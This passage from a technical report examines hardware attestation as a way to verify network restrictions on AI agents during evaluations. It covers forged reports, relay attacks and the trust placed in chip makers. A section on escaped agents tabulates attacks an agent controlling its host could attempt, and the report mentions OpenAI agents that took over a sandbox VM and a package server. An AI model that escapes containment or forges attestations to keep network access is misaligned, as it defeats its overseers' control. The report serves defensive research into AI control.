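In the earlier toy example, the approved gateway leaves the value 90 in its register. An operator with a stolen key could run an open gateway on an ordinary computer, write 90 into a report, add the evaluator's nonce and the hash of the operator's own connection key, and sign the result. All of the evaluator's checks would pass. A public log of approved software would not help, because the 90 in the forged report matches software that is in the log.

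Someone who steals a chip's signing key can forge its reports without having the chip, and can copy or sell the key. If nobody knows when the key was stolen, an evaluator who has stored a report for every run in the past year cannot tell which of that chip's reports are genuine.

If somebody discovers the theft, revoking the key's certificate stops new forgeries. But the theft may go undetected, since a forged report can be indistinguishable from a real one. Intel has procedures for restoring trust in SGX after a compromise, but an operator that still has the machine and the interposer can extract the replacement key too.

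A verifier can reduce its risk of accepting a stolen key by accepting only particular chips. If thieves have extracted the key from one in every 10,000 chips (an invented figure), a verifier that accepts any of 100,000 genuine chips will accept about ten stolen keys, and a forger needs only one. If the verifier accepts only ten named chips, the chance that any of their keys has been stolen is about 0.1%. This assumes that the ten chips are no easier to attack than the rest, which is false if they all belong to a dishonest operator.

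### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

An operator can also deceive a verifier with a genuine report. In a relay attack, an unprotected machine forwards the verifier's challenge to a protected one and returns its answer. Chuang and colleagues did this with Nvidia's confidential computing. They passed the check by presenting the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own, while running AI software without any TEE protection.

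The connection key in the CPU's report normally prevents such a substitution. But the researchers had already forged that report, so nothing trustworthy tied the GPU to the machine. Any scheme that relies on the CPU to verify the GPU has this weakness.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between themselves, and each GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. This encryption protects data from someone who taps the links, but it does not protect against a forged TDX report, because the verifier still relies on Intel's signature for the CPU's part of the evidence.

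A network gateway's connection key has to protect the agent's traffic as well as the evaluator's. The agent's VM should therefore refuse to send data to any gateway that cannot prove it holds the attested key, and the evaluator should check that the VM's measured software enforces this.

Location checks offer a different kind of limit. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes t seconds must come from within

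d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide system for AI chips would need several dozen such servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

This could show that a machine is in the right country, or perhaps near the right data centre. It could not distinguish the attested gateway from another machine in the same room, because ten metres adds only about 67 billionths of a second. It also locates whichever machine holds the key, so an operator with a stolen key could answer from any computer in the right place.

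Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency projects are adding checks that a machine is in a secure cloud or on a list of chips known to be held by trusted parties. Intel similarly suggests that the owners of well-guarded machines can identify them by their certificates. These checks are useful if a third party runs the building, because an evaluator might reasonably trust a large cloud company not to attach interposers to its own servers for a customer's benefit. If the developer owns the building, a certificate showing that the chip is there gives the evaluator little assurance.

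### The maker's power to certify keys

Even if nobody steals a key, the chip maker can create one. Gloria Z points out that anyone able to certify a hardware key can, in principle, produce valid reports for any measurement without a chip. She considers this the hardest part of TEEs to accept.

A customer in the United States checking an American AI developer may not worry much about the chip maker forging reports, because doing so for one developer would put the chip maker's whole confidential computing business at risk. But if the United States and China agreed to limit AI development and wanted to verify each other's data centres, Chinese inspectors would have to assume that the US government could obtain forged reports from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American. American inspectors would have the same concern about reports from Chinese chips.

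Inspecting a chip can miss malicious changes. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers hid one by altering the chip's doping, the impurities added to silicon during manufacturing. The change added no circuitry and left the layout intact, so even an electron microscope would have had great difficulty finding it. He adds that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

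*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats supply-chain compromise by states as a more serious threat than state attacks on individual chips. Opening and modifying thousands of processors one at a time is impractical, but a back door in the design could affect an entire production run.

### Making the evidence harder to forge

An interposer is visible, so a guard or inspector has a reasonable chance of finding one, but the operator may have removed it before an inspection. If an operator can extract a key in 45 minutes, an inspection a week later will find an ordinary server whose key has already been stolen. Guarding therefore has to begin before the operator is first alone with the machine and continue without a break. It also works only if the guards answer to someone other than the operator.

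Tamper evidence can reduce the need for guards. Some proposals put a security processor in a sealed enclosure that wipes its secrets, or permanently disables the chip, if someone opens it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that enclosures for governance need not be unbreakable, as long as an attack leaves traces that inspectors can find later. Designers of one such enclosure concede that high physical security could take several years to achieve and that early versions may have to compromise. Cankaya would use seals only as an additional layer, because he doubts anyone will soon be able to guarantee them against a highly capable adversary.

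The same paper expects commercial firms to attack mainly through weak firmware and flawed software, leaving physical attacks to better-resourced adversaries. TEE.fail makes this look optimistic. An AI company can easily afford $1,000 of second-hand equipment and an engineer who can use it. What may deter a company is the risk of exposure. Cankaya sets out the condition under which a cheater who wants to stay hidden will hold back:

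chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

Attestation can help deter violations even when the developer could defeat it. A developer could explain a misconfigured network as a mistake, but not an interposer attached to its own server. It would also have to trust the employees involved to keep quiet.

Using chips from several makers protects against some failures. An operator could run two gateways in series, one on an Intel processor and one on an AMD processor, so that a flaw like the one in Milan or a dishonest maker would compromise only one of them. This protects much less against an operator with an interposer, since TEE.fail worked on both makers' chips. Rival states would also need the makers to come from different countries.

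Open hardware makes the maker's claims easier to check. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for a chip's root of trust. AMD's experience suggests that publication helps. After the company released part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, an outside researcher found several flaws. AMD had published nothing about how it protected Milan's root seed, so Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer the mechanism before they could find its weakness.

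However, an open design does not prove that the factory built that design. It also would not have stopped the attacks on the memory bus, which relied on limits that Intel had stated publicly in 2021. Preventing those attacks requires stronger memory encryption.

In the last approach, Cankaya's system of network taps, the two sides don't have to trust the same chip because each relies on its own computers. The inspectors' device could hide secrets in the timing of its signals, so the data centre's owner can receive those signals with its own equipment and send them on at times it chooses. A fibre splitter returns a copy to the inspectors so they can check that the content has not changed.

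Such a system replaces trust in a chip maker with guards, inspectors and much duplicate hardware. The parties must also agree on how to resolve mismatches, because a mismatch might come from cheating or from a random memory error. That effort may be worthwhile for a treaty, but for an ordinary evaluation it is far cheaper to rent machines from a cloud company that neither side controls.

### What is open to an escaped agent

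An agent can't plug in an interposer. The table assumes that each attacker acts alone and that the agent starts in its own VM.

| Attack | Operator that owns the machine | Operator that rents a cloud VM | Agent confined to its VM | Agent that controls the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interposer on the memory bus | Yes | No | No | No |
| Altered memory module | Yes | No | No | On some systems, through software |
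| Extracting Milan's root seed | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it can also rewrite the firmware |
| Side channels from the hypervisor | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Side channels from neighbouring software | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

The bottom row matters for designs such as Airlock, which put the agent and its gateway in separate confidential VMs on one machine. The agent might learn the gateway's secrets through a flaw like Foreshadow without first escaping from its VM. Running the gateway on a separate server removes this possibility.

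A capable agent could realistically take control of the host, since OpenAI's agents took over both a VM surrounding a sandbox and the server that ran a package service. An agent with that control could try the attacks that chip makers do accept responsibility for. For example, AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes how a malicious hypervisor could corrupt a confidential VM's data on fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors.

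An agent trying to reach the internet would probably attack the gateway's software first, because that is more direct than forging a report. Forgery would become useful once the agent had altered the gateway. If a key server gives network credentials only to gateways with good reports, the agent could use a stolen attestation key to keep renewing the altered gateway's credentials.

An operator that is honest but worried about its agents can therefore ignore most physical attacks. It should install firmware fixes promptly, keep agents away from the controllers that can rewrite a server's firmware, and treat an unexplained host restart as a possible attack on the host's keys.

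## Using attestation between developers, evaluators, auditors and customers

AI developers and evaluators have begun to use hardware attestation with one another, mainly to protect secrets. A developer doesn't want to hand over a model's weights, an evaluator doesn't want the developer to see the test questions, and a TEE can hold both and keep them secret. Their evaluation systems prove a good deal about which model was run on which test, but much less about what the model could reach over a network.

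### Attesting a test result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, describes how to show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test:

1. A TEE starts from a published image, creates an encryption key pair and puts the public key in an attestation report.
2. The developer checks the report and sends the model, encrypted so that only this TEE can read it. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
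3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and produces one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a report that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. The TEE publishes this report in a public log and shuts down.

When a customer later uses the model, it runs in a TEE that loads only weights whose hash matches the tested model's. Each reply comes with a report linking the prompt, the reply, the model and its test score, so the developer can't pass the test with one model and sell another.

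The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. To fit the model into the enclave's memory, they compressed it by storing its numbers at lower precision. The compressed model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic chat messages. It got 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

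Schnabl and colleagues list six security goals, but a network boundary is not one of them. The enclave had no network card, but that is a feature of Amazon's product, and the signed result doesn't cover the relay programs outside the enclave. This hardly mattered for a model that only answered questions. For a test of an agent, the parties could have the hardware also sign a hash of the network policy, so that a score obtained under a looser allowlist would carry a different hash.

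### Testing a model without seeing it

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first such test of a company's proprietary model on another organisation's private benchmark. In two pilots, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered unpublished prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons and from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used an open model in place of a proprietary one. The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, the software that coordinated both projects.

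The double-blind method comes closer to a network claim than *Attestable Audits* does. Each side wants to hide code as well as data, but hidden code might send the other side's secrets out. The parties therefore show each other most of their code and black out the rest. Software in the TEE checks that the blacked-out parts call only functions on an agreed list, which allows arithmetic but nothing that can use the network. If the checking software is part of the measured image, each side has hardware evidence that the other's code was checked this way.

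This approach works because both sides submit their code before the test. But an agent writes new programs during the test, and a rule that allowed it only harmless functions would remove most of what a cybersecurity test is meant to measure. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the approach to be particularly important for highly sensitive evaluations, including cybersecurity ones. Those evaluations would also need a gateway that treats the agent's code as hostile.

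Trask and colleagues assume the cloud provider and chip maker will not collude. But the memory bus attacks described earlier don't need the chip maker's help, and in these pilots Google owned both the model and the cloud. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google not to attack its own servers to read their prompts, though the company would have had little reason to take that risk for a benchmark.

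Some evaluators want to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on Tinfoil's confidential computing platform. The trial ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia GPUs. A tool from the UK's AI Security Institute recorded the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, while the weights stayed in the TEE. The post is Tinfoil's own account of its product, presents the trial as a demonstration of feasibility, and names no model developer as a participant.

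Pour Demain's design includes egress controls that restrict and monitor the data leaving the environment, mainly to keep an evaluator from taking out too much information about the model. Pour Demain does not say in the post whether the attestation report covers these controls. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar system. According to the paper, the confidential computing hardware is ready for production, but the part that exposes a model's internals to evaluators still has to be built and tested.

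### Proof that a safeguard ran

Customers of a deployed agent may also doubt whether its advertised safeguards are switched on. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks those that break its rules. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrapper program that contains a published guardrail, runs in a TEE and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The measurement covers the wrapper and the guardrail, but not the company's own agent, which the company loads afterwards and keeps private. For each reply, the hardware can sign a report containing the measurement and a hash of the question and answer.

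Jin and colleagues built this on Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1. In 210 simulated attacks, they altered the guardrail's code, the signed report or the reply, and verification detected every change. The enclave added 34% to response times on average, and producing a report took another tenth of a second.

They warn that proving that a guardrail ran does not prove safety. One of the guardrails they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest company can also study the published guardrail until it finds harmful replies that get through.

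This system attests part of a network policy. The measurement covers the wrapper's published code, which specifies which outside services it calls and what it sends them. But the agent runs in the same enclave as the wrapper, so an agent that found a way to run its own commands there could ignore those restrictions. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the part the company keeps private to prompts, which cannot run as programs.

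The proof also doesn't cover the outside services that ran GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard. The wrapper reached Llama Guard through a commercial service. A valid report shows that the wrapper requested a safety verdict, but the customer has to trust the service's claim about which model produced it.

### Network claims in private inference services

Several companies run AI services in TEEs so that customers can send private data without trusting the company to keep it secret. The companies' published claims are mostly about who can read the data, and customers cannot infer from them which systems the software could contact.

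Cohere's *Remote Attestation* lists the firmware, kernel, program that runs the model and container policy among the measured parts of its encrypted service. A proxy on the customer's side checks the evidence before sending anything. Cohere says customers can rebuild the software from published source code, so a customer could read the code to find out where a prompt might go. Cohere makes no claim on the page about outbound connections.

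NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, including the encrypted channels between its components. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a connection but doesn't limit which connections the software can open. The review also excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform, so it is not evidence that the hardware part of the system is sound.

Schnabl and colleagues note that outsiders can inspect the software environment of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which again concerns the software's identity. Reviewers found unnecessary network interfaces in the protected VMs of Meta's WhatsApp, so a service designed to keep data private can still have unneeded ways for data to leave.

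NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* is more explicit about the limit. It describes how a company can run somebody else's encrypted model on its own servers. The guarantee does not cover flaws in the applications or network connectivity between them, so applications must set up their own secure channels. NVIDIA acknowledges that the server owner cannot be sure a customer's workload is harmless, but the four protections it lists all defend the workload against the host.

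Attested inference is still uncommon among the largest providers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found in September 2026 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented confidential inference, although Anthropic had helped write design principles for it. Google and Amazon offered the underlying hardware but did not expose it through their main model services. None of the evaluation tools from Amazon, OpenAI and Google signed its results. Ansari thinks providers could close the inference gap within two or three years, because the technology already exists and the delay comes from product decisions.

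### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer wants an outside evaluator to test how well an agent can attack computer systems. The evaluator runs the machines. The developer keeps the weights encrypted until it is satisfied with the environment, and an auditor both sides trust reviews the software. The gateway is the one from the earlier example, with three permitted destinations and a register value of 90. Its only outside connection is a private cable to the package mirror, which downloads from the internet.

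| Step | What happens | What somebody must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the policy | The developer and evaluator write down the permitted destinations, what each can reach, and whether the agent may use the internet | Both: that the list of machines and links is complete |
| 2. Review the software | The auditor reads and rebuilds the images for the gateway, the mirror and the agent's VM, and records reference values | Both: that the auditor missed no exploitable flaw |
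| 3. Check the network | The auditor inspects the switches and cables and runs a connection test from the agent's machine | Developer: that the evaluator changes nothing afterwards |
| 4. Attest | The developer sends nonces, and the machines return signed reports | Developer: the chip makers, and that the evaluator has not attacked its own hardware |
| 5. Release the key | The developer's key server sends the key for the weights to the agent's VM | Evaluator: that this is the model the developer will deploy |
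| 6. Run and log | The gateway records each connection in an outside ledger, and the machines attest again every ten minutes | Developer: that nobody has taken over the gateway and falsified its records |
| 7. Sign the result | The agent's VM signs the transcript, the score and the policy's hash | Customer: that nobody has left out other runs |

In Nvidia's version of step 5, a key broker passes the VM's evidence to a separate attestation service, which can use Intel's or Nvidia's own service to check that company's part of the evidence. If everything matches, the VM receives a token, which it exchanges for the key.

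The developer also has to protect the rule that determines which measurements a TEE must have to receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account can edit this rule and obtain the key without attacking a TEE. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until somebody needs to decrypt the weights.

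Suppose an engineer at the evaluator loads a looser allowlist halfway through the run to fix a failed download. The register changes from 90 to 02, as in the earlier example, so the developer's server refuses to renew the gateway's credential for the package mirror. The agent loses its internet access within ten minutes.

But the agent is still running, and the decrypted weights are still in its VM's memory, so the VM's measured software needs a rule that halts the agent and erases the weights if a renewal does not arrive. An agent that has taken over the VM could disable that rule, although it would still be cut off from the mirror. An agent that exploits a flaw in the gateway or mirror, as OpenAI's agents did, may never cause a check to fail.

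The last row of the table describes a weakness in any system that signs results. Trask and colleagues cite research that found one leading developer tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best score. Attestation would have shown that the best score was genuine, but it would not have revealed the other 26. Since every run under this protocol needs a key, an independent key server could publish how many times it released a key, and a customer could compare that with the number of published results. The count would not include runs the developer carried out outside this protocol.

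### Practical obstacles

#### Secret networks

Firewall rules and lists of internal machines would help an attacker, so an operator may not want to show them even to an auditor. A TEE might reduce that disclosure in the same way it hides test questions from a developer. The operator would load its network plan into a TEE running a published checking program, and the hardware would sign only the answer, such as "every path passes through the gateway". The developer would still have to trust that the plan matched the real network.

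#### Frequent changes

Research software can change several times a day, and each change to a measured image requires a new reference value. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the project had to handle partners updating their software at different times and connect organisations without opening new holes in their firewalls.

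Cohere publishes a signed policy with the expected measurements for each release, which is practical for a single product with planned updates. In an evaluation, the operator can keep the gateway in a small image that rarely changes and let the agent's software change more freely. The developer still needs to approve any software that will hold its weights, but the network policy would not need a new review each time that software changes.

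#### Many machines

Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that confidential computing did not support multiple GPUs working together. Pour Demain has since used it with eight. An agent's environment may also include dozens of sandboxes and supporting services, all of which need to attest.

Repeated checks on many machines can make a run fragile. Suppose each check has a 0.1% chance of failing for an innocent reason, such as a lost message. One machine that attests every ten minutes makes 144 checks a day, and the chance that at least one fails is

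1 − 0.999^144 ≈ 13%.

Fifty machines make 7,200 checks a day, and at least one check will almost certainly fail. If the run stops only when a machine misses two checks in a row, the daily chance of a false stop falls to about 0.7%, assuming failures are independent. However, an altered gateway that stops responding could then remain connected for up to 20 minutes. A report with the wrong measurement should still stop the run immediately.

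#### Performance

The cost depends heavily on the hardware and on what the evaluator wants to see.

| Workload in a TEE | Compared with | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B in a Nitro Enclave | The same compressed model on an ordinary CPU | 2.2 times the price per token |
| Llama 3.1 8B in a Nitro Enclave | The uncompressed model on a GPU | 48 times the price per token, 110 times slower |
| OpenClaw agent and guardrail in a Nitro Enclave | A small ordinary cloud machine | 25–38% slower, 18.5 times the hourly price |
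| GLM-5.1 on eight GPUs | The same GPUs without confidential mode | 6.7% slower |
| GLM-5.1 on eight GPUs, with activations recorded | The same GPUs without confidential mode | 33.4% slower |

*Attestable Audits* reports that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but its own prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens give a ratio of 48. The 21.7 figure matches the cost ratio between an ordinary CPU without an enclave and a GPU. Most of the expense came from running a language model without a GPU, so these figures are little help in estimating the cost of a test on current hardware.

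The two GLM-5.1 figures differ because confidential mode encrypts the link between the CPU and the GPU, which slows it. Normally the GPU can replay a stored sequence of hundreds of instructions after a single command. The recording tool prevents this, so the CPU has to send the instructions one at a time over the encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a tool designed for confidential mode could avoid some of the delay.

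A network gateway needs no GPU and should cost less to protect than a model. Engineering time may be the larger expense. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to adopt confidential computing only where expected security benefits exceed development costs, and says that the technology cannot secure an entire system on its own.

### Embedded evaluators, audits and safety cases

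In 2026, AI developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two cases. In March, a METR researcher began three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access.

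Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its provisions on safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified external evaluators test their models.

As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, these commitments and rules concern people's access and independence, and none calls for hardware attestation. The closest thing to a requirement is advice in a RAND report on protecting model weights. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that need its two highest security levels. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a more general gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put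 in place.

Embedded evaluators and attestation would complement each other. An evaluator in the building can inspect switch settings and find out who can log in to the control plane, neither of which appears in a gateway's report. Attestation can cover the hours when no evaluator is checking. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of several areas, including whether internal agents can get around their restrictions, with public reports at least quarterly. A gateway that attested every ten minutes would give evaluators a record to check between their own tests.

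An annual auditor could use the same record to pick dates from the past year and check which network policy the gateway had loaded on each, instead of inspecting the configuration on the day of a visit. The auditor would need to have received the reports as they were made, or to find them in a log that the developer cannot edit. Otherwise the developer could leave out reports from days when the gateway had loaded the wrong policy. When a developer owns the hardware, the auditor also has to consider physical attacks that let the developer forge reports.

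Attestation could also support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue in a safety case for a training run that its agents cannot reach the internet. An attestation report would support only the part of that argument about the gateway's software and policy, not the parts about other routes to the internet and unknown flaws.

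A developer writes most of a safety case before training starts, when the environment may exist only as a plan. Repeated attestation can later show whether the gateway in use is still the one that reviewers approved. In the safety case, the developer could therefore list the expected measurements and commit to pausing the run if a machine reports anything else.
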